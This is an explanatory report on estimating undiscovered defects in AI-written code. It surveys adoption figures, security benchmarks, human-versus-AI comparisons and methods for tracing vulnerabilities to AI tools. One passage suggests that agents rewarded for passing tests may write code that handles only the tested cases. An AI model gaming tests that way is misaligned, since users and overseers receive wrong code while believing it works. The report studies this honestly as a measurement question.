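# Estimating Undiscovered Defects in AI-Written Code

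## What is a latent defect, and why estimate it before it surfaces?

A software defect is a flaw in code that can make a program behave wrongly under some conditions. A latent defect is one that nobody has found yet in code that a team has released or merged into its shared code base. It stays latent until a user, a tester or an attacker runs into it. Large programs generally contain latent defects, and software engineers have had statistical methods for estimating their number since the 1970s. Estimating it matters more now that AI systems write much of the new code at large software companies. It is an open question whether the old methods, combined with recent studies of AI-written code, can forecast how many latent defects are accumulating.

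### A defect that waits for 29 February

Suppose a subscription service needs a function that takes a date and returns the same day one year later, so that it can set a customer's renewal. A programmer, or an AI system, writes this in the language Python:

```python
from datetime import date

def one_year_later(d):
    return date(d.year + 1, d.month, d.day)
```

The function correctly returns 1 March 2028 when given 1 March 2027. When given 29 February 2028, Python raises an error because the resulting date, 29 February 2029, does not exist.

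The flaw in the last line is the defect. A failure happens when something triggers a defect and the running program does the wrong thing. Here, the failure is a renewal that does not go through on leap day. One defect can cause thousands of failures, or none. If the function sits behind a web form where anyone can type a date, and the error crashes the server, an attacker can take the service offline at any time by typing 29 February. The defect is then a vulnerability, meaning a defect that an attacker can exploit. Publicly listed vulnerabilities usually receive a number in the CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) catalogue.

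Authors use different terms for defects. In its standard for classifying software anomalies, the engineering association IEEE (2010) defines a defect as any shortfall from requirements or specifications that needs repair or replacement. It reserves "fault" for a defect that someone encounters while the software is running. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues) uses "fault" throughout, and calls a fault dormant until some input activates it. It also places an error, meaning a wrong internal state, between a fault and a failure. Many errors never reach the user, for instance because the program overwrites a wrong value before using it, so a defect can go unnoticed even after the program has triggered it.

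The leap-day defect is hard to find by chance. Four years usually contain 1,461 days, and only one of them triggers it. A tester who tries 100 random dates will miss it about 93% of the time, and one who tries 1,000 will still miss it about half the time. If the team merged the function on 1 March 2024 and the service only applies it to the current date, the function will run for almost four years before its first failure. Yet this is an easy case, because there is a single bad input and experienced programmers know to check it. According to Avižienis and colleagues, most of the faults that remain in large, complex software depend on rare combinations of internal state and outside requests, and engineers struggle to reproduce them even after a failure.

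How long a defect stays hidden depends on how the program is used as much as on its code. Suppose a clinic's website runs the same function on dates of birth to work out when each child turns one. Roughly one child in 1,461 has a leap-day birthday, so a site that handles 10,000 children a day will fail about seven times on its first day, and somebody will probably fix the function that week. The two programs run identical code but differ in their operational profile, which is how often each kind of input or use occurs in practice. Estimates based on ordinary use carry over poorly to vulnerabilities, because an attacker can go straight to the one input that ordinary users almost never supply.

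### The accounting

The IEEE standard gives a defect three possible states: inserted, detected and removed. It then deals only with the ones that somebody has detected, for the sensible reason that nobody can classify a defect before finding it. Latent defects are the ones still in the first state, and simple bookkeeping gives their number:

latent defects now = defects introduced so far − defects found and removed so far

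The number on the left is the hidden stock. The equation is slightly simplified, since it leaves out known defects that teams don't fix, new defects that repairs introduce, and unnoticed defects that disappear when old code is deleted. The larger difficulty is measuring the terms on the right, because a project's bug tracker lists the defects people found, but no comparable list exists of the defects they introduced.

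Two rates determine the stock of latent defects. The injection rate is the number of defects per unit of merged code that get past review and testing. The discovery rate is the chance, per unit of time, that somebody finds and removes a given latent defect. The number of discoveries in a year depends on both, because it is roughly the discovery rate multiplied by the stock that past injection built up.

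A low count of discovered defects can mean good code or little searching. Suppose one project has 20 latent defects, and heavy testing gives each a 50% chance of discovery within the year. Another has 1,000, but hardly anyone is looking, so each has a 1% chance. Both can expect ten discoveries, since 20 × 0.5 = 1,000 × 0.01. If each records ten, then leaving aside new code, the first project ends the year with 10 latent defects and the second with 990. Counts of observed failures have the same weakness, because people rarely see failures in a program that few of them use.

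Before failures occur, teams have already made most of the decisions that an estimate would help with, such as whether to release, how long to keep testing, and how many reviewers to assign. A team that ships the renewal service in December 2026 gets its first evidence of the defect on 29 February 2028, when customers' renewals fail. By then, other programs may depend on the function.

### Four different things to estimate

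"How buggy is this program?" can mean several things. Avižienis and colleagues define fault forecasting as estimating the present number of faults, their future incidence and their likely consequences. For software under test, it also helps to estimate the chance that the next period of use will reveal a defect nobody has seen before. This is an example of what statisticians call the missing mass, the probability that the next observation is of a kind not seen so far.

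These quantities can disagree about which of two programs is worse. Consider two more inventions:

- A photo editor has 200 latent defects. Each causes a failure once in 10,000 hours of use, and each failure costs the user about $1 in lost time.
- A payment system has 3 latent defects. Each causes a failure once in 3,000 hours, and each failure costs $10,000. The system also has a display glitch that its makers know about and have not fixed, which appears once every 20 hours and costs ten cents.

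| Quantity | Photo editor | Payment system | Worse program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent defects left | 200 | 3 | Photo editor |
| Failures per hour of use | 0.020 | 0.051 | Payment system |
| Chance of meeting a new defect in an hour | about 2% | about 0.1% | Photo editor |
| Expected harm per hour | $0.02 | about $10 | Payment system |

The failure rate adds up how often each defect strikes, known or unknown. The chance of meeting a new defect leaves out the glitch, because people have already seen it. Expected harm weights each failure by the harm it does, and by this measure the payment system is about 500 times worse, despite having far fewer latent defects. Fixing the glitch would remove 98% of the payment system's failures but only about 0.05% of the harm. A good estimate of one of these quantities can therefore be nearly useless to someone who needs another. The example shows why IEEE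 has organisations record a defect's severity separately from the probability that it will cause further failures.

### How much code AI now writes

The most detailed measurement comes from Google, where Tran, Lewis and colleagues (2026) followed 3.52 million code changes that the company's engineers submitted between April 2025 and April 2026 for *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production*. Google's tools log the origin of each changed byte while the engineer is working, so researchers mostly avoid having to decide afterwards whether an AI system wrote a given piece of code. Among submitted code with a known origin, the AI-generated share rose from 28.99% in April 2025 to 68.62% in March 2026. This share includes everything from autocompleted lines to the output of coding agents, which are AI systems that carry out programming tasks over many steps.

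Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous autumn and 25% in 2024 (Semafor, *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated*, 2026). The AI company Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged as of May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. OpenAI also reports a share of 75% or more, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026).

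These companies build AI models, so we can't assume their figures hold for everyone else. Sonar, a firm that sells code-checking tools, surveyed 1,149 people who write code or manage those who do. On average, they estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of the code they contributed in 2025. That category is looser than the companies', and the figure is self-reported. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) compares the survey with Google's number and concludes that the industry-wide share remains unmeasured.

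Because open-source code is public, anyone can in principle count how much of it AI wrote. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026) reports an estimate by Daniotti and colleagues that AI generated 29–30% of the Python functions written by US contributors on GitHub at the end of 2024. Later counts mostly rely on marks left by coding agents, which are patchy. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) searched more than 180 million repositories for four kinds of trace and found over 320,000 agent-attributed commits (recorded changes) a month. It found 850,157 commits by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in one snapshot. Searching for the agent's own account, the signal most adoption studies use, would have found only 3.3% of them. Even the combined total is a lower bound, because some tools leave almost no trace in commits. Amplifying's *Agent Trends* (2026)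 tracks pull requests (proposed changes that others can review before merging) on public GitHub, and found an agent's mark on 32.5% of its sample through late September 2026. It also misses agents that leave no mark.

### Why volume matters

Total output has grown along with AI's share of it. GitHub's chief operating officer, Kyle Daigle, said in April 2026 that the platform had seen 1 billion commits in all of 2025 and was now seeing 275 million a week (quoted in Willison, 2026). That is about fourteen times the 2025 weekly average, though the figure mixes human and AI work, and commits vary in size. At Anthropic, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company warns that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, but that matters less for counting defects, since unnecessary code can contain them too.

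Suppose AI-written code is no worse per line than human code. Google's engineers reverted AI-written changes about 0.9 times as often as human-written ones, which gives this assumption some support. A team that merges 100,000 lines a year, with one latent defect per 1,000 lines, adds 100 latent defects a year. If it merges eight times as much code of the same quality, it adds 800. To keep adding only 100, the new code would need to have one-eighth as many latent defects per line. How the total number of undiscovered defects then changes depends on whether the team also finds them faster.

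The assumption of equal quality may also be harder to sustain as the volume of code grows, because the injection rate counts defects that get past review, and reviewers may not keep up. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. Chen and Stratton conclude that review had become a bottleneck. This is evidence of strain, but longer reviews could also mean that reviewers were catching more defects. Bodkin and colleagues, however, found that human review comments per line of code fell in leading open-source AI projects as output rose.

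*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, sponsored by a vendor of AI code review. Of those surveyed, 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, and 47% said their organisations rely on AI agents to review code those same agents wrote. Automated review does catch real defects. In a retrospective test, Anthropic found that having Claude review every change would have stopped roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. But a reviewer that shares the author's blind spots may miss the same defects, and nobody can tell how many from the list of defects it caught.

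Three bodies of work help estimate the number of latent defects. Reliability growth models use statistics to extrapolate from the history of defect discoveries in a program to future failures or remaining defects. Capture-recapture, which biologists developed to count wild animals, estimates the size of a population from the overlap between two or more samples, such as the defects that two reviewers find independently. Empirical studies compare AI-written code with human code on measures such as bugs, reverts and vulnerabilities, and they are the main source for any estimate of the injection rate.

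## How often does AI-written code contain defects?

Researchers can only estimate the injection rate indirectly, by testing code that an AI system has just written or by following AI-written and human changes on their way into a code base. Their results look contradictory. On one 2026 benchmark, the best coding agent left a security hole in most of the working code it wrote. In another 2026 study, an agent's programs crashed far less often than the standard Linux utilities they copied.

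### Security benchmarks

In 2021, Pearce and colleagues tested GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that completes code as a programmer types, on 89 scenarios in which security mattered. About 40% of the programs it wrote contained vulnerabilities, according to Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori's *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (2025). That version of Copilot is obsolete, but later testers have used the same basic method. They ask for working code without mentioning security, then check whether the result is safe.

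Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) presents an industry version of the test, covering 11 new models and 80 tasks. The best model, GPT-5.5, wrote secure code on 68% of the tasks. The average across the more than 100 models Veracode has tested over the years is 56%, which its *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026) describes as virtually unchanged from a year earlier. Models passed 63% of the tasks in Python but only 30% in Java. Veracode sells code scanning and an AI repair tool, and recommends both in its announcement. Veracode also tested the models without the tools and reviewers that surround them in practice.

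The average depends heavily on the choice of tasks. According to Veracode, the tasks cover four types of vulnerability. *Is AI-Generated Code Secure?* (Veracode, 2026) gives a pass rate of 15% for cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a website to run malicious code in another visitor's browser. If the four types carry equal weight, models must have passed about 70% of the tasks on the other three.

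*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) gives coding agents a harder test, based on 150 real vulnerabilities. The researchers removed the code around each vulnerability and asked agents to write it again from a description that didn't mention security. For each vulnerability, agents had to write a function in one task, a whole file in another and a larger part of the project in a third. Hidden tests checked whether the new code worked and whether a known attack succeeded against it. Five of the six agents wrote working code on about 90% of the 450 tasks. Claude Fable 5 most often wrote code that was both working and secure, on 25.1% of tasks, and the others did so on 16.4% to 24.7%. About 72% of the working solutions from OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol failed the security tests.

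The agents did best on checks that belong to the code they were writing, such as memory bounds, where 34% of attempts succeeded. They did worst, with fewer than 1% of attempts succeeding, where safety depends on an unstated policy, such as which data a response may reveal.

These figures shouldn't be applied to ordinary code, because Wu and colleagues deliberately drew hard cases from publicly listed vulnerabilities and added some from security experts' own companies. Every task comes from a mistake by the original developers, so their failure rate is 100% by construction, and the benchmark can't show whether AI does worse than people. Several team members work at Alibaba, whose Qwen model helped write the tests and was one of the six models evaluated, though it ranked in the middle.

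In *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026), Claude Code, running Sonnet 5.5, attempted a different set of 48 tasks five times each, and 86.7% of the attempts produced code that worked and was secure. The models differ, but most of the gap between 25% and 87% probably comes from the tasks. Six tasks produced insecure code on all five attempts, accounting for about 30 of the 31 insecure attempts, so running the same agent again would have helped very little.

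When Wu and colleagues added one sentence asking for secure code, GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 24.7% to 46.2%. *SecureVibe* (2026) found, on a different benchmark, that the same model planned and tested for the relevant security property more often when its solution was secure. A company that gives its agents security instructions should therefore expect fewer vulnerabilities than the headline scores suggest, although more than half of GPT-5.6-Sol's solutions still failed with the added sentence.

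### Human and AI versions of the same function

Benchmarks like these lack a human baseline. Cotroneo and colleagues built one from 507,044 functions that people had published on GitHub, 285,249 in Python and 221,795 in Java. They had three AI models write their own versions of each function from the short description attached to it. Static-analysis tools, which look for suspicious patterns without running the code, then checked all four versions. The table gives the share of functions with at least one warning.

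| Author | Python, defect warning | Python, security warning | Java, defect warning | Java, security warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 55.5% | 5.6% | 34.3% | 3.0% |
| ChatGPT | 38.7% | 8.0% | 35.3% | 8.2% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 61.0% | 8.0% | 69.9% | 19.6% |
| Qwen-Coder | 62.5% | 5.7% | 27.2% | 6.1% |

Cotroneo and colleagues conclude that AI models are better than people at Python and much worse at Java. That is true of the average of the three models, but leaving out one model reverses each result. The AI average becomes worse than the human figure in Python without ChatGPT, and better in Java without DeepSeek-Coder.

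The defect columns also count many things that are not really defects. About 47% of the warnings on human Python code came from one rule against using parts of a program that convention marks as internal, which experienced programmers often do on purpose. More than a third of Qwen-Coder's Python warnings were about unused arguments, which are usually harmless. The security columns are more consistent, since code from all three models drew more warnings than human code in both languages.

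These models are old, however; "ChatGPT" here means GPT-3.5 from April 2023. They also wrote each function without seeing the program around it. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026), an extended version of the study, added the language C and found the opposite security result there, with fewer high-severity memory-safety warnings in AI code than in human code. It also tested Claude Opus 4.8, a much newer model, on 600 tasks. The model's code drew defect warnings on about two thirds of the tasks and security warnings on about a third, but the tasks came from a set that the team had selected for being prone to such issues.

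### Ten Linux utilities, written again

Fuzz testing runs the program, so it avoids the problem of harmless warnings. A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of random or mutated inputs and records every crash and hang. *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (Shafique, Miller and Heymann, 2026) used this method to compare ten standard Linux utilities with new versions written by Claude Opus 4.8 agents. The utilities range from `cat`, which prints files, to `make`, which builds other software. The agents worked from the published manuals and could not read or run the originals. Other agents then audited each program for security problems, for up to 20 rounds.

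Fuzzing exposed 19 distinct failures in the human versions and 5 in the AI versions. The human programs had several classic memory errors, such as reading past the end of an array, whereas the AI programs had none in their own code. Three of the AI versions' five failures were hangs, against four of the human versions' 19, so Shafique and colleagues' claim that the AI code was more likely to hang holds only as a share of failures. Some failures came from libraries that both versions call. Excluding those leaves 13 failures in the human versions and 2 in the AI versions, or about 0.18 and 0.03 per 1,000 lines of code. Both of the remaining AI failures were calculations so slow that they looked like hangs.

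This is good evidence that AI agents can write robust programs when experts supervise them closely. But a fuzzer detects only crashes and hangs, and the AI programs had many other defects during development. The AI version of `less`, which displays text files, accepted but ignored 11 command-line options while passing 1,217 of its 1,221 tests. The AI version of `make` passed every test its agents had written and more than 20 audits, but at first it could build little beyond a simple C program. The researchers found the missing features by using it to build the Linux kernel and 17 other software packages, and adding them took about another week. Some of the robustness also came from leaving out functionality. For example, the AI version of the file-transfer program `tnftp` avoided one crash because it silently discards accented letters and other non-English characters that a user types at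 its prompt.

### Google's C++ code

Tran and colleagues give the most detailed comparison of AI-written and human-written code that has been through ordinary industrial review, though their quality comparisons use C++ only. AI-written changes failed to build about 1.3 times as often as human-written ones. Sanitizers, which check a running program for memory errors and similar faults, also flagged them about 1.3 times as often. Reviewers left nearly twice as many comments on them that the author had to resolve before merging. After merging, however, AI-written changes were reverted only about 0.9 times as often as human-written ones, as mentioned earlier.

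Tran and colleagues infer that automated checks and reviewers catch the serious errors before or immediately after deployment. If so, the build failures take up time but do not add to the injection rate. The low revert rate is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because developers revert a change only when they notice a problem and decide to undo the whole change. A defect like the one that occurs only on 29 February would not affect the revert rate for years.

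Warnings on the merged code are closer to what a forecaster needs. AI-written C++ had 0.94 times as many correctness and safety warnings per 1,000 lines as human code. The ratio was 1.25 for errors in handling numbers and 0.71 for errors in managing memory lifetimes. These are static-analysis warnings rather than confirmed defects, and the build and revert ratios are not adjusted for the size or difficulty of the changes. The AI category also combines different tools and models used over a year.

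### Why the results disagree

Much of the disagreement arises because the studies looked at different code. The security benchmarks test first drafts on tasks where mistakes are easy to make, whereas Google's revert rate covers reviewed code of every kind. An agent could introduce a vulnerability on most security-critical tasks and still have few changes reverted, because such tasks are rare, reviewers catch the mistakes, or nobody has noticed them yet.

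The age of the models explains some of the rest. GPT-3.5 is three years older than the Claude model that rewrote the Linux utilities. Newer models don't seem to fix everything, since Veracode's average has barely changed. But Veracode's test leaves out the agents, audits and test runs that probably account for much of the improvement elsewhere.

The choice of denominator can even reverse a comparison. At Google, the median AI-written change touched 89 lines, and the median human one 33. AI-written changes were reverted 0.9 times as often as human ones per change, which becomes 0.9 × 33/89 ≈ 0.33 times as often per line. For build failures, the ratio falls from 1.3 per change to about 0.48 per line. These per-line figures are rough because medians are a poor guide to total lines. For the GitHub functions, the same correction makes AI code look worse, because Improta and colleagues found that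 AI versions have about half as many lines as human ones. Qwen-Coder's Python functions drew defect warnings 1.13 times as often as human functions, or about 2.3 times as often per line.

The better denominator depends on the purpose. A forecaster who knows how many lines of code a company merges needs a defect rate per line. But if an AI system uses 89 lines for a job that a person would do in 33, the rate per line makes its code look better than it is.

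### Code that passes its tests and is still wrong

Most teams decide whether new code works by running tests, which check only a sample of a program's behaviour. The leap-day function passes any set of tests that leaves out 29 February. If a programmer writes a function without looking at the tests, a pass is fair evidence that the function works on similar inputs. The evidence is much weaker when an agent keeps revising its code until the tests pass, because almost everything it submits will eventually pass.

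An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a team gives an agent 100 easy tasks and 100 hard ones. Each attempt has a 90% chance of being correct on an easy task and a 10% chance on a hard one. The tests accept every correct attempt and catch 80% of the wrong ones.

- With one attempt per task, 120 attempts pass. Of these, 20 are wrong, or 17%.
- If the agent retries until it passes, all 200 tasks end with passing code. About 66 of the solutions are wrong, or 33%.

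With the same model and tests, retrying doubles the share of wrong code because it lets through the hard tasks, most of which would have failed after a single attempt. The example assumes that each retry is independent, but a real agent reads the error message. It may do better by fixing the underlying problem, or worse by handling only the cases in the tests. Rewarding a model for passing tests during training can have a similar effect. Wu and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason why agents rarely consider how attackers might use their code.

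Several groups have measured how often AI-written code passes its tests but is still wrong, using SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problem reports from open-source Python projects. The benchmark counts an AI system's patch (its proposed fix) as correct if it passes hidden tests from the project's own fix. *SWE-ABS* (2026) describes an attempt to strengthen those tests. About 20% of the patches that had passed the original tests failed the new ones (2,184 of 11,041). All the patches came from the 30 top-ranked agents.

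In *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.8's patches passed the hidden tests on 85.0% of the tasks. An AI auditor then wrote new tests, looking for inputs on which a patch failed but the human fix succeeded. Patches for only 58.2% of the tasks passed these as well. The paper describes the loss as about a quarter of the passing patches, but a drop from 85.0% to 58.2% is a loss of 32%.

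Human reviewers rejected even more. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the AI evaluation group METR recruited four maintainers, the developers who decide what a project accepts. They reviewed 296 AI patches from three projects, mixed with human ones, without knowing which were which. About half of the AI patches that had passed the tests would not have been merged. That figure is adjusted for the maintainers' own inconsistency, since they accepted only 68% of human patches that the projects had merged years before. Some rejections concerned style rather than defects, and the agents couldn't respond to feedback as a human contributor would. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

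Stricter tests can also reject good code. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), the SWE-ABS team had to revise or remove its new tests on 53 of the 500 tasks because they required details specific to the human fix. Tests that agents write for themselves have the same weakness. In *SWEPatchTest* (2026), the set-up best at rejecting wrong patches caught 88.6% of them but accepted only 50.2% of the correct ones. So some of the patches counted in the 20% and 32% figures may be valid.

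Those two figures also lack a human baseline. The human fix defines the right answer, so its error rate is zero by construction, just as the original developers' failure rate on Wu and colleagues' benchmark is 100% by construction. An auditor looking for faults in the human fixes would presumably find some.

### What a forecaster can use

The injection rate is roughly a product of three quantities:

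injection rate ≈ defects per line in the draft × share that tests miss × share that reviewers miss

Each study informs a different part of it.

| Study | Result | Part of the injection rate it informs |
|---|---|---|
| Veracode | 44% of outputs vulnerable | Vulnerabilities in drafts, on risky tasks |
| Wu and colleagues | 75–84% of tasks not both working and secure | The same, on very hard tasks |
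| *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* | 13% of attempts not both working and secure | The same, on a different set of tasks |
| Cotroneo and colleagues | Functions with defect warnings: 0.7 to 2.0 times the human share | AI drafts compared with human code, older models |
| Shafique and colleagues | 2 failures in AI-written code, 13 in human code | AI compared with human code, after heavy auditing |
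| *SWE-ABS* and Ma and colleagues | 20–32% of passing patches wrong | Defects left after testing, before review |
| METR | About half of passing patches not mergeable | What reviewers reject, including poor style |
| Tran and colleagues | 0.9 times the reverts per change, 0.94 times the correctness and safety warnings per line | AI compared with human code, after testing and review |

The least certain input is the share of defects that reviewers miss. None of these studies measures it, and any absolute estimate depends heavily on it. Ma and colleagues note that the average fix in SWE-bench Verified involves 14 lines of code. If 20–32% of passing patches are wrong, there would be 14 to 23 wrong patches per 1,000 lines before review. Reviewers who caught nine in ten would leave 1.4 to 2.3, and reviewers who caught half would leave 7 to 11. Bug fixes also require more difficult decisions per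 line than most new code does, so even the lower figures may be too high for ordinary work.

A ratio to human code is easier to defend. The best single figure is Google's 0.94, because it is per line and after review, so a central estimate of about one seems reasonable. Google's reverts suggest a low estimate of about a third of the human rate per line. The fuzz tests would support an even lower ratio, but only for ten programs under expert supervision. At the high end, five of the six defect comparisons from the GitHub functions give 1.4 to 2.3 times the human rate per line, after adjusting for the AI functions being shorter. The AI functions were unreviewed drafts by older models, so twice the human rate is a fair upper limit for most reviewed code today.

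That gives a range from one third to twice the human rate. If human code has one latent defect per 1,000 lines, as assumed earlier, the team that merges 800,000 lines a year would add between about 270 and 1,600 latent defects a year. This range covers defects in general. For vulnerabilities in security-sensitive code, failure rates in the 2026 benchmarks ranged from 13% to 84%, depending mostly on the tasks. A forecaster would need to know how much of the new code is security-sensitive before applying those rates.

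## How many defects have surfaced, and what do the counts miss?

If AI-written code adds latent defects at anything like these rates, some should already have been found, but the public record is small so far. Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* tracks vulnerabilities that AI coding tools introduced. The lab scanned 46,831 security advisories, the public notices that describe vulnerabilities, and found 78 cases up to 24 March 2026. The count is low partly because it is hard to establish who wrote a piece of code, and partly because most AI-written code is young and few of its defects have had time to surface.

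### Tracing a vulnerability to its author

According to the methodology page of the Vibe Security Radar, the lab works backwards from each advisory:

1. Find the commit that fixed the vulnerability.
2. Trace the fixed lines back through the version history to the commit that introduced the flaw.
3. Look in that commit for traces of an AI tool, such as a co-author line, a bot's email address or a standard phrase in the commit message.
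4. Have a language model read both commits and judge whether the suspect one really caused the vulnerability.

The second step relies on SZZ, a 2005 method named after its inventors' initials. SZZ takes the lines that a fix deleted or changed and uses the standard command `git blame` to find the last commit to touch each one. It treats those commits as the suspected sources of the defect.

The leap-day function shows how this can go wrong. A programmer might fix it by inserting two lines above the faulty one:

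```python
    if d.month == 2 and d.day == 29:
        return date(d.year + 1, 3, 1)
```

This fix only adds code, so SZZ has no earlier line to trace. If the programmer rewrites the faulty line instead, SZZ traces it to the commit that introduced the defect, unless someone has since renamed the variable `d`, in which case SZZ attributes the defect to the renaming commit.

*AGENTSZZ* (Lyu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports that 17% of bug fixes in a Linux kernel dataset only add lines, and that in another 7% the cause is in a different file from the fix. In one case, the fix was in a device driver but the cause was a rewrite of a shared library four years earlier. On 1,500 kernel fixes, 45% of the commits that basic SZZ flagged had introduced the bug, and it found 58% of the commits that had. An AI agent that searches the history more freely raised these figures to 79% and 71%. The Radar's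 language model should rule out many of the wrongly flagged commits, but it only examines commits that `git blame` has already identified. Defects that stay hidden for years are probably the hardest to attribute, because later edits have had more time to replace the original lines.

Even when SZZ finds the right commit, the AI tool may have left no mark on it. Claude Code's own account appears on only 3.3% of the Claude Code commits that Khosravani and Mockus detected. They identified almost all the others by standard phrases in the commit messages. OpenAI's agent Codex is harder to find this way. A separate dataset lists 814,522 pull requests by Codex, but Khosravani and Mockus found its mark on only 843 commits. This is because projects often squash a pull request into a single commit when they merge it, which erases the agent's name. The Radar can recover some of the erased names from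 GitHub's records.

Attribution also errs by crediting agents with code they didn't write. Khosravani and Mockus checked 80 of their commit-message matches by hand, across several agents, and could confirm only 75%. In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) audited 325 merged pull requests that carried an agent's mark. The agent had made all the substantive changes in 67% of the pull requests, and a human had made all the substantive changes in 6%. Most of the rest mixed agent and human changes.

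### From 78 cases to several hundred

The Radar found 6 AI-linked vulnerabilities in January 2026, 15 in February and 35 in March, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*. Georgia Tech's own account, *Bad Vibes*, puts the total for seven months of 2025 at about 18.

A single project contributes a lot to the steep rise. About 20 of the 74 cases confirmed at that point came from OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, as did five of the ten most recent cases on the tracker's page. A burst of attention to one popular project could explain much of the increase. Recorded vulnerabilities of all kinds have also risen sharply, which APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) attributes partly to people examining code that they used to ignore.

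Hanqing Zhao, who founded the Radar, estimates that the true number is 5 to 10 times higher, or roughly 400 to 700 cases. He bases this on projects like OpenClaw, which has more than 300 advisories and, he says, relies heavily on AI-written code. Its developers have removed most traces of AI tools, so the team could confirm a link to AI for only about 20 of the advisories. If AI wrote all the vulnerable code in OpenClaw, the true count for that project is about 15 times the confirmed one.

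That makes 5 to 10 a reasonable guess, though it may be too high for projects that leave the traces in place. It may also be too low overall, because the method needs a known fix to start from, and only 24% of the advisories the lab scanned came with one. If AI tools caused the same share of the vulnerabilities without a known fix, this gap alone would multiply the count by about four. In explaining his estimate, Zhao mentions only missing traces, not missing fixes.

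In The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*, Zhao also says that the figure is a lower bound and should not be read as a ratio. Dividing 78 by 46,831 gives 0.17%, but the other advisories are those in which the team found no sign of AI, which doesn't establish that a human made the mistake. For similar reasons, the tracker can't show which tool is safest. Claude Code appears most often, but Zhao attributes this mostly to the signature it always leaves, whereas Copilot's inline suggestions leave no trace.

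The project's documentation calls its numbers "a strict lower bound", which is slightly too strong. Georgia Tech SSLab acknowledges there that the results may contain errors, and some of those could be false positives.

Even a count of 700 would include only vulnerabilities that someone has already found and published. Ordinary defects have no equivalent of the CVE catalogue. If a renewal service failed on leap day, the defect would normally appear only in one company's bug tracker, if anywhere.

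### Do bug fixes follow AI commits?

Khosravani and Mockus tried a broader measure that includes ordinary bugs. For each bug fix made by a human, they checked whether an AI agent had written the previous commit to the same file. They then divided the agent's share of these previous commits by its share of all commits in the project. If an agent made 20% of a project's commits but 6.6% of those just before a bug fix, the ratio would be 0.33.

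Khosravani and Mockus found that ratio for Claude Code, and ratios of 0.38 for OpenHands and 0.56 for Aider, two other coding agents. They take this as evidence against the idea that AI commits introduce more defects than human ones. They also call it the weakest of their quality measures, because their archive is missing 15–46% of the more recent commits and the commit that appears to precede a fix is often not the real one.

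They did not correct for the age of the code, which matters because Claude Code had existed for only about eight months when they took the snapshot. If a human fixed a file in April 2025, the previous change to that file may well have come before anyone on the project used the agent.

A simple model gives an idea of the size of this effect. Suppose an agent writes a constant share of a project's commits from the start of the eight months, and its commits are exactly as likely to precede a bug fix as human ones. Suppose also that the time between a fix and the previous change to the file averages *g* months and follows an exponential distribution. The expected ratio is then:

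ratio = 1 − (g/8) × (1 − e^(−8/g))

With an average gap of nine months, the ratio is 0.34, almost exactly what Khosravani and Mockus found for Claude Code. It rises to 0.57 with a gap of four months and 0.88 with a gap of one month. The code's young age could explain the whole result in quiet projects but little of it in busy ones. The projects in Rahman and colleagues' study were busy. Among files that changed again after a merge, the median wait was about ten days. If the census projects are similar, something else must account for most of the low ratio.

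One possible explanation is that the measure counts only fixes by humans. Developers who let an agent write their code may also let it fix the bugs, and the measure misses those fixes. In the same projects, 55% of Claude Code's commit messages mention a bug fix, compared with 42% of human commit messages. The 0.33 ratio is therefore a worse estimate of the injection rate than the Google comparison.

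### Warnings that stay and lines that change

Another approach avoids the guesswork of SZZ by starting from code that an AI tool is known to have written and following it forward in time. Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, did this with 302,579 commits, each with an explicit AI signature, from 6,299 GitHub projects. They ran static-analysis tools on the files before and after each commit, and attributed a warning to the commit if it was new and was on a line the commit had changed.

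Of the 484,366 issues found, 89.3% were code smells, meaning untidy code that is harder to maintain, such as an unused variable. Another 6.0% were possible correctness errors and 4.7% were risky security patterns, so only about one issue in nine could be a defect. The correctness warnings came from just 1,650 commits, about 18 per commit, so one coding mistake or one checker error may often be counted many times.

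Some of the warnings certainly pointed to real defects. In the web-scraping project Firecrawl, the AI agent Devin wrote a function that passes on an undefined variable, `cache`. The function raised an error whenever that line ran, and the maintainers took 42 days to fix it.

Of the issues that Liu and colleagues could track, 22.7% were still present in the latest version of the code. The share hardly depended on age:

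| Time since the commit | Issues still present |
|---|---|
| Less than 3 months | 21.3% |
| 3–6 months | 28.2% |
| 6–9 months | 19.4% |
| More than 9 months | 22.8% |

If every issue had the same chance of removal each month, the oldest group would have the fewest surviving issues by a clear margin. One explanation is that developers remove most issues within weeks and leave the rest indefinitely, but the groups may also differ in other ways, such as their tools and projects.

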